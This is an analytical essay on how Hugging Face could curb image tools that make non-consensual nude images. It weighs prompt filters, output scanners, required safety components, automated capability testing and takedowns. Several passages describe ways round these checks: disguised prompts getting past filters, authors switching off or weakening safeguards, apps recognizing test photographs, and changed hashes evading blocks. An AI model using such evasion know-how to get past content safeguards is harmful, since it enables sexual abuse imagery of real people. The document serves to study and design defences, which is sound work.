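Hugging Face stores files and runs apps, and several of these arguments apply to only one of those activities. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, distinguished between them in 2022, in a case that Gorwa and Veale describe. A YouTuber had trained a text generator on posts from a notoriously hateful message board and uploaded it to the site, where visitors could download it or try it in the browser. Delangue called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but said the model could stay if its author added disclaimers and disabled the browser demo and one-click deployment. Staff later blocked all access to the model. The case is a loose precedent, because it concerned hate speech and the company had no content policy covering it at the time, but it shows Delangue treating a live demo as harder to justify than the downloadable model.

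The point about downloads matters a lot for stored models, because existing copies keep working after Hugging Face deletes a file. Deletion affects only people who don't have a copy yet, though even that may be useful. The security expert Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that freely distributing models stripped of their safeguards creates obvious risks, although determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves.

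The same point has much less force for a Space that runs on Hugging Face's machines, because the company's hardware generates every new picture. If Hugging Face stops the Space, that app stops making pictures for everyone. The author can take the code elsewhere but must find another host and probably pay for a GPU. Visitors must find another app or learn to run a model themselves, so a host can most easily stop those without technical skills. Bouchaud and Semenzin observe that people typically use cloud services to generate the images, which makes abuse easier for this group.

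The objection about research would also be weaker if Hugging Face filtered only the image editors it runs, because researchers could still download the models and study them unfiltered. The filter would restrict researchers who lack a suitable GPU and depend on the free pool, but the company could make exceptions for them.

Hugging Face is more like an app store that also covers the running costs than like GitHub or a cloud provider. Gorwa and Veale recorded in November 2023 that visitors could run models on Hugging Face but not on GitHub, so GitHub resembles only Hugging Face's storage service. A cloud provider does run its customers' software, but the customer usually pays and has to find an audience. Hugging Face gives away computing time and lists the resulting apps in a public, ranked directory.

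Some cases fall in between. An author who rents a GPU from Hugging Face looks more like an ordinary cloud customer, though Hugging Face then earns money from the app. If a Space sends photographs to another company's service, that company generates the images and is better placed to check them. Hugging Face can also sometimes tell what a stored file is for without running it. In June, Transformer found more than a dozen LoRAs from a single user that were explicitly intended for making fake nudes of prominent people in and around politics. The defense that a tool is general-purpose does not cover such files.

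Hugging Face has little justification for relying on tool authors to prevent the images when a tool is built specifically to nudify people, whether the company stores the tool or runs it. It has a much better case for not policing what people do with general models after downloading them. Responsibility is harder to assign when a general image editor has no filter and runs on the company's machines. Both can be responsible in that case, because the editor's author is best placed to install a check and Hugging Face is best placed to insist on one.

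How much Hugging Face should insist on depends on three further questions. The first is whether it can check prompts, pictures or the tools themselves at a tolerable cost and error rate. The second is whether removing tools reduces abuse or just moves it. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people, uploaders moved them to Hugging Face, according to Qiwei and colleagues. The third is what the law requires of a host, even where the company would prefer to leave responsibility to the tools' authors.

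## Can Hugging Face check prompts, images or tools across its platform?

Hugging Face reportedly ruled out filtering prompts and scanning outputs across its platform. It could still require developers to include a safety component in their image editors, or test each editor to see whether it will undress someone. All four measures can use much the same software for recognizing sexual requests and pictures, but they differ in where that software runs and who can switch it off.

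| Measure | Where the check runs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering prompts and uploads | Between the visitor and the model | Disguised or ambiguous requests |
| Scanning outputs | Between the model and the visitor | Sexualized pictures without nudity |
| Requiring a safety component | In each Space author's code | Authors who remove or weaken it |
| Testing each tool | Outside the Space, before or after publication | Tools that change later, or behave differently during a test |

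### Filtering prompts and uploads

The simplest prompt filter looks for listed words. Civitai tried this on its own image generator, blocking prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* found that the generator still made non-consensual sexual images of other celebrities. Most of the people in AI Forensics' sample were not public figures, so a longer list of names would not have helped them.

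Newer filters use a language model to score the whole request. Hugging Face's AI & Society team, which works on research and public policy, has published two versions of such a filter. The *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* describes the first as a minimal safeguard that people can add to a demo without a powerful computer or a noticeable delay. The filter gives each request a score between 0 and 1, and whoever installs it chooses the score above which the app refuses. The team trained it to give high scores to requests to undress or clearly sexualize a real person, and low scores to harmless changes of clothing.

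Neither version's page has a date or mentions AI Forensics, so the filters can't be counted as a response to the July report. They are consistent with the company's statement that it was working on the gap in developers' safeguards. The Joint Economic Committee also asked whether Hugging Face maintains machine-learning filters, and these provide a partial answer. The company maintains one that authors can install, but that doesn't mean it runs the filter on the site's traffic. The second version had 31,271 downloads in a month, but this figure can't be used to count the Spaces that use it, because an app that restarts often can download the same files many times.

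A text filter cannot take the photograph into account. "Take off the top layer" could mean removing a raincoat or a dress, and the words alone may not show that the person is a child. Checking the uploaded photograph as well would help. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) describes a moderation model that takes text and pictures together and answers a yes-or-no question about them, such as whether a request breaks a given rule. The model has 3.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), about 14 times as many as Hugging Face's filter, so it would need more computing power for each request.

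### Scanning outputs

An output scanner examines the finished picture, so clever phrasing in the request doesn't help a visitor get past it. It can also catch nudity that nobody asked for. But it can reject a picture only after the GPU has done the heavy computation to generate it.

Few of the Spaces whose code AI Forensics reviewed had moderation, and most of those used Stable Diffusion's safety checker. The checker relies on CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP is trained so that a picture and a caption describing it have similar embeddings.

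The checker first computes an embedding $v$ for the new picture. It then compares $v$ with 17 stored embeddings, $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, each representing an unwanted concept. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Each concept has its own threshold, $t_i$, and the checker flags the picture if, for any concept,

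$$\cos(v, c_i) + a > t_i$$

The adjustment $a$ is normally zero. It rises to 0.01 if the picture resembles one of three further "special care" concepts, which makes the checker slightly stricter. The standard version of the software then replaces a flagged picture with a black one.

This calculation doesn't use the photograph the visitor uploaded, so the checker treats an invented nude and a faked nude of a classmate alike. It would probably also pass some of the abusive pictures people requested from the decoy Spaces, since Bouchaud and Faddoul note that some users wanted to pose women sexually while keeping them dressed. A prompt filter trained on such requests has a better chance of stopping them.

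Bouchaud and Semenzin do not report how often the checker makes mistakes, and there seem to be no recent published figures for its accuracy on edited photographs. An author can also switch it off with a small change to the code.

### How often the filters make mistakes

The best recent measurements are for prompts. The page for *ncii-guard-v02*, the second version of Hugging Face's filter, reports a test on 980 requests, 70 of which sought NCII. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter caught 60 of the 70 (86%) and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 910 (1%). With only 70 abusive requests in the test, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 76% to 92%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut the wrong flags from nine to two but increased the missed abusive requests from 10 to 12.

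Those results are for plainly written English. The team also rewrote the test prompts in 35 ways to test disguised requests. The median catch rate fell to 73% at the 0.5 threshold, and the most effective disguises got about half of the abusive requests through. Ordinary rewording was much less effective at evading the filter, which caught every request in two sets that only changed the vocabulary. Hugging Face warns against using this version on other languages, a serious limitation because AI Forensics' decoys received submissions in 33 languages. The company describes the filter as a signal for human reviewers, not an automatic block.

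Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms if abuse is rare. Abuse was common among the 1,081 requests that AI Forensics' decoys received, if we count as abusive the 655 that sought to sexualize the person in the picture. A filter that caught 95% of abusive requests and wrongly blocked 5% of the others (rates invented to keep the arithmetic simple) would block about 622 of those 655 requests and 21 of the other 426, so about 97% of its blocks would be correct.

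A popular general editor might instead receive 100 abusive requests among 10,000. The same filter would block 95 of those, along with 495 of the 9,900 ordinary requests, and only about 16% of its blocks would be correct. The share on real editors is unknown, because the decoys' traffic may not be typical. With Hugging Face's measured error rates, the results look better:

| Filter | Correct blocks if 655 of 1,081 requests are abusive | Correct blocks if 100 of 10,000 are abusive |
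|---|---|---|
| Assumed: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 5% | 97% | 16% |
| Hugging Face's filter at 0.5: catches 86%, wrongly blocks 1% | 99% | 47% |
| Hugging Face's filter at 0.95: catches 83%, wrongly blocks 0.2% | Over 99% | 79% |

The 79% figure is uncertain because it depends on a rate estimated from only two mistakes. Disguised requests would lower every figure in the last two rows.

If only 16% or 47% of blocks are correct, that is a good argument against automatic bans but a much weaker one against automatic refusals. An innocent user who is merely asked for another prompt loses a few seconds, and even the assumed filter would wrongly refuse only one ordinary request in 20. Suspending accounts on the same evidence would be indefensible, since in the 16% case most of the blocked requests are innocent. Sending every flag to a human reviewer would be fairer but expensive on a site with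 this much traffic.

Missed requests are the other problem, because people can try again. Suppose each attempt had an independent one-in-seven chance of passing, roughly the filter's measured miss rate on plain English. After five attempts, about 54% of users would have got at least one request through. Real attempts are not independent, and someone who learns how the filter fails will do better. A host could pause anyone who is refused several times in a row across all its Spaces, whereas a Space's author would normally know only about refusals in their own app.

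Imperfect filters seem to reduce abuse. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, researchers told WIRED that filters added since January 2026 appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people with Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users still obtained explicit material by describing it indirectly. This evidence is observational, and other changes to the service may have contributed, but it is some reason not to require that filters be perfect.

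### Why other people's code is hard to filter

xAI could add filters to Grok because it runs the whole service. OpenAI is in the same position. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "safety stack" that the company carried over from the previous version of its image generator. The company's own code handles each request from start to finish, so its engineers know where to find the prompt and the picture.

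Hugging Face doesn't have this advantage with a Space. The author decides whether visitors type a request, choose it from a menu or press a button that sends an instruction written in the code. Some image editors pass the visitor's text to a language model that rewrites it before the image model receives it, so a filter's result could depend on which version it checked. The Space might return the picture as a file, a link or part of a video. In a Docker Space, the author can use almost any software.

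A Space's author could avoid a central filter by encoding text and images so that Hugging Face could not interpret them in transit. If the Space calls another company's image service, Hugging Face might not handle the final prompt or the original output. So Hugging Face is probably right if it meant that no single external filter could work on every Space regardless of what the author does.

Most popular image editors, however, use the same library, Gradio. Bouchaud and Faddoul found it in 83% of the 55 top "trending" image-editing Spaces, or about 46. Hugging Face owns Gradio, which has standard components for text boxes and pictures. It also maintains Diffusers, a software library that many Spaces use to run image models. A filter offered through either library could reach many apps without a separate design for each one, although developers could stay on an older version or edit the library's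 code.

Hugging Face has more control over Spaces that use its free GPU pool. Developers use a small Hugging Face package to mark the function that needs a GPU, and the company's system then assigns one to run it. In principle, the company could check the function's inputs and outputs and refuse to return a flagged image. Developers choose what to pass to the function, so the data might not be readable, but Hugging Face could require readable data as a condition of free GPU use.

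No published test shows how well such checks would work or what they would cost. Hugging Face would also have to automatically examine what people submit to other people's apps, including private photographs. The company could limit the checks to public image editors and discard the data afterwards, but some users would still reasonably object. These are real drawbacks, but they do not make the checks technically impossible.

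### Requiring a safety component

Hugging Face could require any public image editor to run an approved filter on prompts and outputs. The Space's author would connect the filter, since they know where the code handles both, and Hugging Face would not have to work this out for every Space from outside. The company already offers a prompt filter that is small enough for this. It could add an output scanner and include both in its templates.

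Hugging Face's staff sometimes write the app themselves. In *Demo for this model on Spaces*, an employee, multimodalart, told a model's developer that the open-source team had built a demo of the model with an AI agent, using the free GPU pool, and offered to transfer it to the developer's account. The company could add a filter to every demo it makes this way before handing it over, without having to persuade anyone or analyze unfamiliar code.

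Other authors could delete the filter, set its threshold so high that it never refuses, or run it and ignore the result. Hugging Face stores the code of every Space, even when it is hidden from the public, so it could use a language model to look for missing filters, much as AI Forensics did. Reading the code this way would take little effort, but it is a poor way to detect a filter that is present but doesn't work, because that requires someone to use the app.

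The rule also needs to define an image editor. If it applies only to Spaces that authors have put in that category, people will choose another category. Applying it to everything that outputs a picture would require a nudity filter even on a Space that draws weather maps. A sensible scope might be any public app that accepts a photograph and returns an altered one, which Hugging Face could often detect from the app's Gradio components.

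### How AI Forensics' prototype tests a Space

Bouchaud and Faddoul wrote their technical note partly to answer people who had argued that moderating Spaces was infeasible because they consist of arbitrary user code. Their approach is to use the app as a visitor would, without examining its code.

Hugging Face publishes metadata about each Space, including its category and framework, so a testing program can list the image editors built with Gradio. Gradio automatically gives most apps an API, which lets other programs operate them. The testing program can therefore submit a photograph with a request to undress the person in it, then collect the result, without anyone opening a browser.

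Next, it checks whether the picture is sexually explicit. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest two kinds of software for this. NudeNet detects particular body parts and marks where they appear, so a tester can set a rule about which exposed parts count. A classifier based on CLIP classifies the picture as a whole. It is better suited to sexual scenes with little visible nudity, but its decisions are harder to explain.

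The program then checks whether the output still shows the same person. ArcFace, a face-recognition model, converts the faces in the original photograph and the output into embeddings. Photographs of one person should produce similar embeddings even when the pose or lighting changes. If the similarity exceeds a chosen threshold, the program treats the two faces as the same person's. Bouchaud and Faddoul also mention DeepFace, a library that can make this kind of comparison.

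A Space fails the test if its output is explicit and the face matches. Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that the similarity threshold is arbitrary. The program will miss fakes in which the model has slightly altered the face if the threshold is too strict, and will count a different person as a match if it is too loose.

The researchers say they built and deployed such a system and that it found "multiple" Spaces capable of undressing arbitrary people as of August 2026. They do not report how many Spaces they ran it on, how many it flagged or how many flags a person confirmed. They also do not give the threshold, error rates or cost. They describe software that could do each job but do not say which combination they used. Their result shows that the method can find some offending Spaces, but "multiple" could mean three out of five or 30 out of 3,000.

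A rough calculation suggests that computing costs would not be prohibitive. If Hugging Face tested 10,000 image editors with five requests each, and each request took 30 seconds on one GPU, the tests would take about 417 GPU-hours. At the company's listed price of $23.50 an hour for eight GPUs, that would cost about $1,200. The number of editors, requests per editor and time per request are all guesses, and the total leaves out the face and nudity checks, engineers' time and human review of disputed results. But even ten times that computing cost would be small for a company of Hugging Face's size.

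### What a capability test can miss

The prototype cannot operate every Space. About nine of the 55 trending editors did not use Gradio, and the author of a Gradio Space can turn off API access. Unlike an outside group such as AI Forensics, Hugging Face could solve the second problem with a publishing rule that keeps the API open to its own tester.

A request can fail because the Space is asleep, out of GPU time or broken, and a tester should record those cases as unknown, not as refusals. Even a refusal isn't conclusive, because another wording or a second attempt may succeed.

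Testing before publication would stop some tools from reaching the public, but it would delay every author. Authors can also change a Space at any time. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* attributes the difficulty of moderating AI uploads in general partly to how quickly they evolve. Because a Space rebuilds when its code changes, the company could repeat the test at each rebuild. It would also need occasional surprise tests, since an app can load a different model from elsewhere without any change to its code. An author might program an app to recognize the test photograph and refuse only that one, so the tester should vary its pictures and requests.

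The prototype also does not cover tools that make fake nudes of celebrities from a name alone, because there is no uploaded face to compare. Bouchaud and Faddoul call this a main limitation of the method and suggest adding software that recognizes celebrities. They note that few of the NCII requests they received concerned public figures. But their sample came from image editors, where people upload a photograph, so it provides little evidence about text-to-image tools or LoRAs of famous people.

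In the United States and many other countries, nobody can lawfully run the same test for CSAM, because producing the image is a crime whatever the purpose. MIT's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes an alternative that its researchers developed with Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit. Without generating an image, they examine how a LoRA changes a model's internal workings and infer whether someone has specialized it for a harmful purpose. The method works better for purpose-built add-ons than for general editors, which may be able to produce CSAM without being specialized for it.

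*Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (Budd, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes another image-free approach, which looks for signs of illegal pictures in a model's training data, but it leaves controlled experiments to future work. Knowing what is in the training data would not be enough to show whether a model can generate CSAM. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites research in which models could do so even after their developers had filtered the data. For now, a host that wants to stop image editors from sexualizing children has to rely mostly on tests with adults' pictures and on filters that refuse sexual edits of anyone who looks young.

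### Explicitness, identity and consent

The prototype adds the face comparison because an explicit output alone does not show that a tool makes NCII. The model might have replaced the person in the photograph with someone who doesn't exist, or the user might have asked for a nude in the style of an old painting.

The face comparison can also miss a victim whose face the model has changed, though they may still be recognizable from a tattoo, a bedroom or the caption under the picture. This is tolerable when testing tools, because an editor that preserves faces will usually do so on the test picture. It would matter more if Hugging Face used the same comparison to decide which users' pictures to block.

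Even with a perfect match, a platform can't tell whether the person pictured consented. An adult might be editing their own photograph, or one of a partner who agreed. Someone may also have consented to one use of a picture and not another. In the interview published by Lawfare, the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles said that some people who sell intimate pictures of themselves regard it as a kind of theft when others reshare or edit them. Image analysis can't show the terms on which a person shared a picture. Hugging Face also acknowledges that its prompt filter measures the risk of NCII, not whether anyone consented.

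A capability test partly avoids this problem because the host can test the tool without knowing whether a particular user had permission. If an image editor creates a nude from a stranger's photograph without requiring evidence of consent, the host knows it will do the same for anyone. The host still has to decide, as a matter of policy, whether offering such a tool without safeguards is acceptable.

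Since seven of the nine models AI Forensics tested complied with a simple request, a strict test might flag most unfiltered image editors on the site, including many made for innocent purposes. Deleting them all would be excessive. It would be better for Hugging Face to notify the author, require a filter and run the test again. It could reserve immediate removal for tools that advertise undressing.

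### Does the prototype refute Hugging Face's statement?

The prototype scans the output of its own tests. It never has to intercept the images that other visitors make, which is the difficult part of scanning a platform full of other people's code, so it mostly doesn't show whether Hugging Face could run such checks across its platform.

Still, Hugging Face can test a Space by submitting a photograph and looking at the result, without understanding how the app works. The prototype therefore undermines the broader defense that arbitrary code makes these Spaces impossible to moderate. The evidence is good enough to call automated testing feasible for popular Gradio editors, but not to say how accurate it would be. A pilot on a few hundred Spaces would provide error rates if people checked both the flagged Spaces and a sample of those that passed.

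Requiring a safety component is also feasible, at least for authors who cooperate, and Hugging Face has already written part of the software. Tests could then catch many of the authors who don't cooperate. Central filtering of Gradio editors on the company's own GPUs looks possible but is unproven, and a reliable filter for every Space probably isn't feasible. The reported statement is defensible if "across the platform" means every app on the site, but wrong if it means that Hugging Face can do nothing systematic about the image editors people are most likely to find.

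## Does removing tools after complaints work?

Removal on notice means taking content down after someone reports it, instead of looking for it in advance. Hugging Face has used this method since at least July 2025, when journalists found thousands of tools on the site for imitating real people, many of them clearly meant for pornography. The company removed some of the tools the journalists listed and left others up, and a year later it still hosted many like them. The tools were mostly LoRAs of famous women, which people download and run on other computers, so the episode only partly shows what would happen if the company removed Spaces.

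### The 2025 re-uploads

Civitai used to be the main place to find LoRAs of real people. In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it demonetized content showing real people and made it harder to find, 404 Media reported. In May it announced that it would lose credit card payments on May 23, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The day before, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including innocent ones. It said it had to do this to continue talks with specialist payment companies. Civitai also cited new AI regulations in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

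Users had expected this. Earlier in May they had begun organizing an archive on Discord, a chat service, and they copied LoRAs from Civitai to Hugging Face with a batch-upload program that Hugging Face also hosted. Because the copies had names like "Test model", the archivists built a separate website to index them. A visitor could enter a model's old name, its former Civitai address or its hash (the file's digital fingerprint) and get a link to the copy.

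404 Media found the copies the same way. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and they shared a spreadsheet of the models' names, web addresses and hashes. 404 Media entered these into the archivists' website and located more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face did not respond to its requests for comment.

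Transformer reported that the models were still up more than a week later. It also found dozens of LoRAs with explicit filenames, and one model meant for sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Tousignant, the company's head of communications, asked people who knew of such content to report it on the site or email the details. She did not answer when asked whether the company was searching for such content proactively, or why it had not acted on 404 Media's findings.

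Transformer then sent Hugging Face the address of every model in its article. By 24 July the company had removed only some of them. One that remained was a video model of the actress, and the model's description referred to a film released when she was 15. Hugging Face had not banned the few users who had uploaded much of the material, and a brief search found many more such models from the same accounts.

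Transformer's notices were about the best a host could receive. They gave exact addresses, came from a news outlet about to publish, and concerned files whose names often made their purpose obvious. A woman who finds a LoRA of herself would probably have less influence. But Transformer checked soon after sending the list, and Hugging Face may have removed more later.

When Transformer looked again in June 2026, the model of the teenage-looking actress was gone. Most of the uploaders still appeared to have accounts, though some or all of their content had disappeared. The site still hosted many LoRAs for making fake pornography of well-known women, including some who became famous as teenagers, and none of the LoRAs of political figures that Transformer found had an age gate. The company seems to have dealt with much of what people reported in 2025 without keeping similar material off the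 site.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) makes Hugging Face look slower to act than the evidence supports. It cites 404 Media for the claim that some re-uploaded models stayed up for nearly five months "despite multiple requests". The requests 404 Media described were for comment. The five-month figure comes from Transformer and refers to how long the model of the actress had been online, not how long the company had ignored a complaint. That model must have been uploaded to Hugging Face around the end of February 2025, well before Civitai's ban, so the ban did not cause the upload.

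### How many of these models there are

The best-known count predates the ban. *Deepfakes on Demand*, by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, reported almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of identifiable people. People had downloaded these models about 15 million times. Nearly all of the models came from a list of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024.

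For a closer look, the researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for image models named after Stable Diffusion or Flux, two popular model families. They dropped the rarely downloaded ones and labeled the other 15,349 by hand, using names and descriptions. About 2,080 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted women. The 96% figure applies only to this smaller group, not to all 35,000. The researchers generated no images, so they measured the models' apparent purpose and not how people used them.

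Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) give newer figures in *Monet*. They searched eight hosts by keyword and had a language model classify the descriptions of what they found. They counted only text-to-image models that advertised a use at least one major host prohibits or restricts. Many were for fetish content or copyrighted characters, and only 935 across all eight hosts were for deepfakes or real people's likenesses.

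| Source and date of the data | What it counted | All hosts studied | On Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deepfakes on Demand*, December 2024 | Models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai | 34,439 | Not studied |
| *Deepfakes on Demand*, December 2024 | Hand-labeled deepfake models | About 2,080 | 197 |
| 404 Media, July 2025 | Re-uploads of real-person models that Civitai had banned | Not studied | More than 5,000 |
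| Wang and colleagues, May 2026 | Models openly advertised for prohibited or restricted uses | 23,947 | 621 |

The methods differ too much to show a trend, but Hugging Face was evidently a minor host of these models until Civitai removed them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that more than 29,000 models on the two sites matched suspicious search terms. The terms included "realistic" and "girl", so the count probably includes many models that have nothing to do with real people.

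The figure of 621 is too low for a different reason. A keyword search can't find a file called "Test model" that has no description. When Wang and colleagues instead followed links from an archive site, they found 3,820 files for the kinds of models they were studying, in 942 Hugging Face repositories. About 80% of those repositories had a blank description or none, and only 12% carried the "not-for-all-audiences" label. This is a serious problem for a system that depends on reports, because a woman who searches Hugging Face for her own name won't find a LoRA of her to report if its title and description don't include that name.

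### Rules without enforcement

Hawkins and colleagues compared these models with the hosts' written rules. At the time, Hugging Face's policy banned content published without the consent of the people it represented. None of the model descriptions the researchers examined mentioned consent, so all 197 deepfake models on the site probably broke the rule. By July 2025, 404 Media could find nothing in the policy that explicitly banned likeness models. The company may have dropped the clause in the version dated April 2025, or 404 Media may have read the clause more narrowly than the researchers did.

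Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but, before May 2025, allowed models that could make them. Uploaders therefore kept their preview pictures clean and hinted at the models' purpose in tags. Civitai was much stricter about children. It said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for CSAM and that it removed another five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for photorealistic images of minors.

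The same site, with many of the same users, had tens of thousands of models in a category it tolerated and no visible ones in a category it checked at upload. This is some of the best evidence that enforcement matters more than the wording of a policy. But it is weaker than it looks, because people who make tools for CSAM have more reason to hide them, and a search of names and descriptions would miss disguised ones.

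### How Hugging Face has decided individual cases

When a host acts mainly on complaints, what it removes depends partly on who complains. In 2023 Hugging Face took down two models that apparently let users make recordings of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. Gorwa and Veale found that staff had cited the license of the underlying voice software, which forbids political uses. In *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, 404 Media reported that a co-founder also said impersonating people without their consent broke the company's own terms, but it found similar models of Joe Biden, then the US president, still online.

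The argument about consent applied to Biden as much as to Xi, and so did the argument about the license if the Biden models used the same software. The timing also looked bad, because Hugging Face had confirmed a few weeks earlier that China was blocking its site. A more innocent explanation is that someone complained about the Xi models and nobody complained about the Biden ones. The company published a partly redacted request for one of the Xi models and none for the other, and Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether a government, the software's owner or an ordinary user had requested the removals.

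Even the innocent explanation reflects badly on Hugging Face. If impersonation without consent was against the rules in 2023, the rule also covered LoRAs of thousands of actresses and influencers, most of whom presumably never knew the files existed. GitHub had handled a similar request differently in 2021, when a Beijing industry association asked it to remove Xi voice models, saying they broke Chinese law. GitHub apparently declined to remove them worldwide.

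Gorwa and Veale write that sites like Hugging Face generally hesitate to delete a model that has any beneficial use, and prefer to make it harder to reach, for example by requiring a login or turning off the browser demo. Hugging Face's staff blocked the hate-speech text generator completely in 2022 only after failing to find a license or gate that would limit it to research. Deciding to delete a LoRA for making fake nudes of one named woman is much easier, because it is hard to think of a legitimate use for it.

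### What happened at other hosts

Civitai's ban went further than anything Hugging Face has done about likenesses, and payment companies influenced it more than victims' complaints did. Payment companies soon had a similar effect on Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the site "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, and that the models' creators were running out of easy places to host them. Creators can keep moving removed models only while another host accepts them, and in 2025 that host was Hugging Face.

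Wang and colleagues describe a "mass migration" from Civitai to an archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules on several kinds of content. Nearly half of the models in their data with an April creation date appeared on the archive that day. But uploads of the kinds of models they studied hardly changed on Civitai, with 451 in April and 446 in May. Copying is therefore a better description than migration, because collectors made backups while most uploaders carried on as before, at least until Civitai banned content depicting real people in late May.

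In 2019, the creator of an app that made fake nude images from photographs of women withdrew it after a public outcry, and other people posted copies on GitHub. GitHub disabled copies that users flagged, but Gorwa and Veale found several still online in late 2023. GitHub's policy at the time banned pornographic content but did not clearly cover software that could produce it.

In 2024 GitHub invited comments on a draft rule on such tools. One user objected that people who want deepfakes would easily find them elsewhere while lawful projects suffered, and asked whether kitchen knives should be illegal too. GitHub still adopted a rule, which now bans projects designed for or promoting non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). It took effect in May 2024, according to *An Ecosystem of Exploitation*, a page by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a US campaign group. In *VICTORY!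 Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, NCOSE claims credit because GitHub began considering the change a week after appearing on the group's annual list of offenders, but concedes that GitHub never acknowledged the campaign.

GitHub then removed several repositories, including a face-swapping program that NCOSE says people used to make 95% of deepfakes. Neither page gives a source for that figure or describes what happened to the code afterwards. The removal probably came too late to do much good, because newer image generators were already replacing face-swapping programs, which took a lot of skill to use.

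### When removal reduces access

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains the most pessimistic figure. The researchers collected links to models that users shared in early 2026 on a 4chan board where people request fake nudes. Of the 1,451 models whose publishers described them as sexual, nearly all were on one archive site. The original hosts, almost always Civitai or Hugging Face, had deleted 63% of those at least once, but people could still download them. Cui and colleagues conclude that hosts should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication.

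That conclusion may be right, but the figure does not mean that 63% of deleted models survive. The researchers counted only working links, so their sample could not include models that were no longer available anywhere. The same limitation applies to the 997 models that Wang and colleagues found on an archive after Civitai removed them. 404 Media's investigation comes closer to measuring a survival rate because it started from a list of deleted models. About a tenth of them reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. Others may have survived elsewhere, so the true rate could be much higher.

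The models that survived were also harder to find. Civitai had listed them in its search results with the person's name and sample pictures. On Hugging Face they had meaningless names, and a user had to know about a separate index. Transformer knew about the index and found the files easily. The Discord channel behind the archive had hundreds of members, whereas Civitai's celebrity models had been downloaded 15 million times. Many casual users probably never followed the files to Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have published download counts from before and after the move, so the size of the drop is unknown.

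Removal seems most useful when it takes the tools off a site where casual users look for them. It does little to stop collectors who already have copies, especially if the host announces the deletion in advance and another site will host the files.

Hugging Face could achieve much more with each complaint than it did in 2025, for example by banning accounts as well as removing files. Wang and colleagues traced the 3,820 archived files to only 424 accounts, so a few hundred bans would have covered all the files. Banned users could open new accounts, but they would have to upload their files again.

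Another option is to block a file's hash once staff have removed it, so that nobody can upload an identical copy. The Zurich spreadsheet already contained hashes for the models Civitai had deleted, and Hugging Face could have compared them with its own files without examining any pictures. An uploader can get around this by changing the file slightly, which changes its hash. But people also use hashes to find the copies through the archive's index, so someone would have to update the index after each change. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share hashes with each other, which would help the next time a site like Civitai deletes models.

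Deleting entire repositories could remove harmless files too. The researchers found two repositories that held the same 9,982 files, of which they had identified 365 as models for prohibited or restricted uses. Some of the rest may be just as bad but better disguised, while others are probably harmless.

Even removing every LoRA would mostly protect celebrities. Of the explicit LoRAs of specific people that Cui and colleagues found, 98.6% were of famous women, because training one takes a couple of dozen photographs or more. Yet about 56% of the fake nudes on the 4chan board showed people who were not famous. The classifier used for that estimate was right 88% of the time on a test set, so the exact share is uncertain. For victims who are not famous, the main danger is a general tool that works from a single photograph, as many Spaces do.

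### Why a Space is different from a file

If Hugging Face deletes a LoRA of a particular woman, replacing it means training another, unless someone has saved a copy. The code of a Space that can undress images of anyone is little use without a GPU, but visitors can open another Space instead. Most of the leading models complied with AI Forensics' test request, so the next image editor on the list would probably work just as well.

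Suppose, for illustration, that 50 Spaces on the site will undress a person in a photograph. If Hugging Face removes one, a visitor loses perhaps a minute finding another. If it removes 40, the search takes a few minutes more, because ten are left. Access falls sharply only when nearly all of them have been removed or given a filter. Removal after complaints is badly suited to achieving this because complaints arrive one at a time and tend to concern the best-known tools. Capability testing is better suited because it can find many offending Spaces at once.

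If Hugging Face did remove nearly all of them, the effect should last longer than it does with files. Free GPU hosting requires a 30-day wait, so a ban would significantly delay an author who had no spare accounts, whereas a banned LoRA uploader only has to register and upload again.

Some visitors would go elsewhere. Indicator, a publication that tracks digital deception, found that ten leading nudify websites received more than 10 million combined visits in October 2025. Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as six cents an image for such services. Wang and colleagues found that two companies that run image models online for customers offered 3,930 of the models in their study, so some people can use a LoRA without downloading it or owning a GPU. 404 Media quotes researchers at ISD, a think tank that studies online harms, who concluded that takedowns "cannot be the only tool" against the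 spread of this technology.

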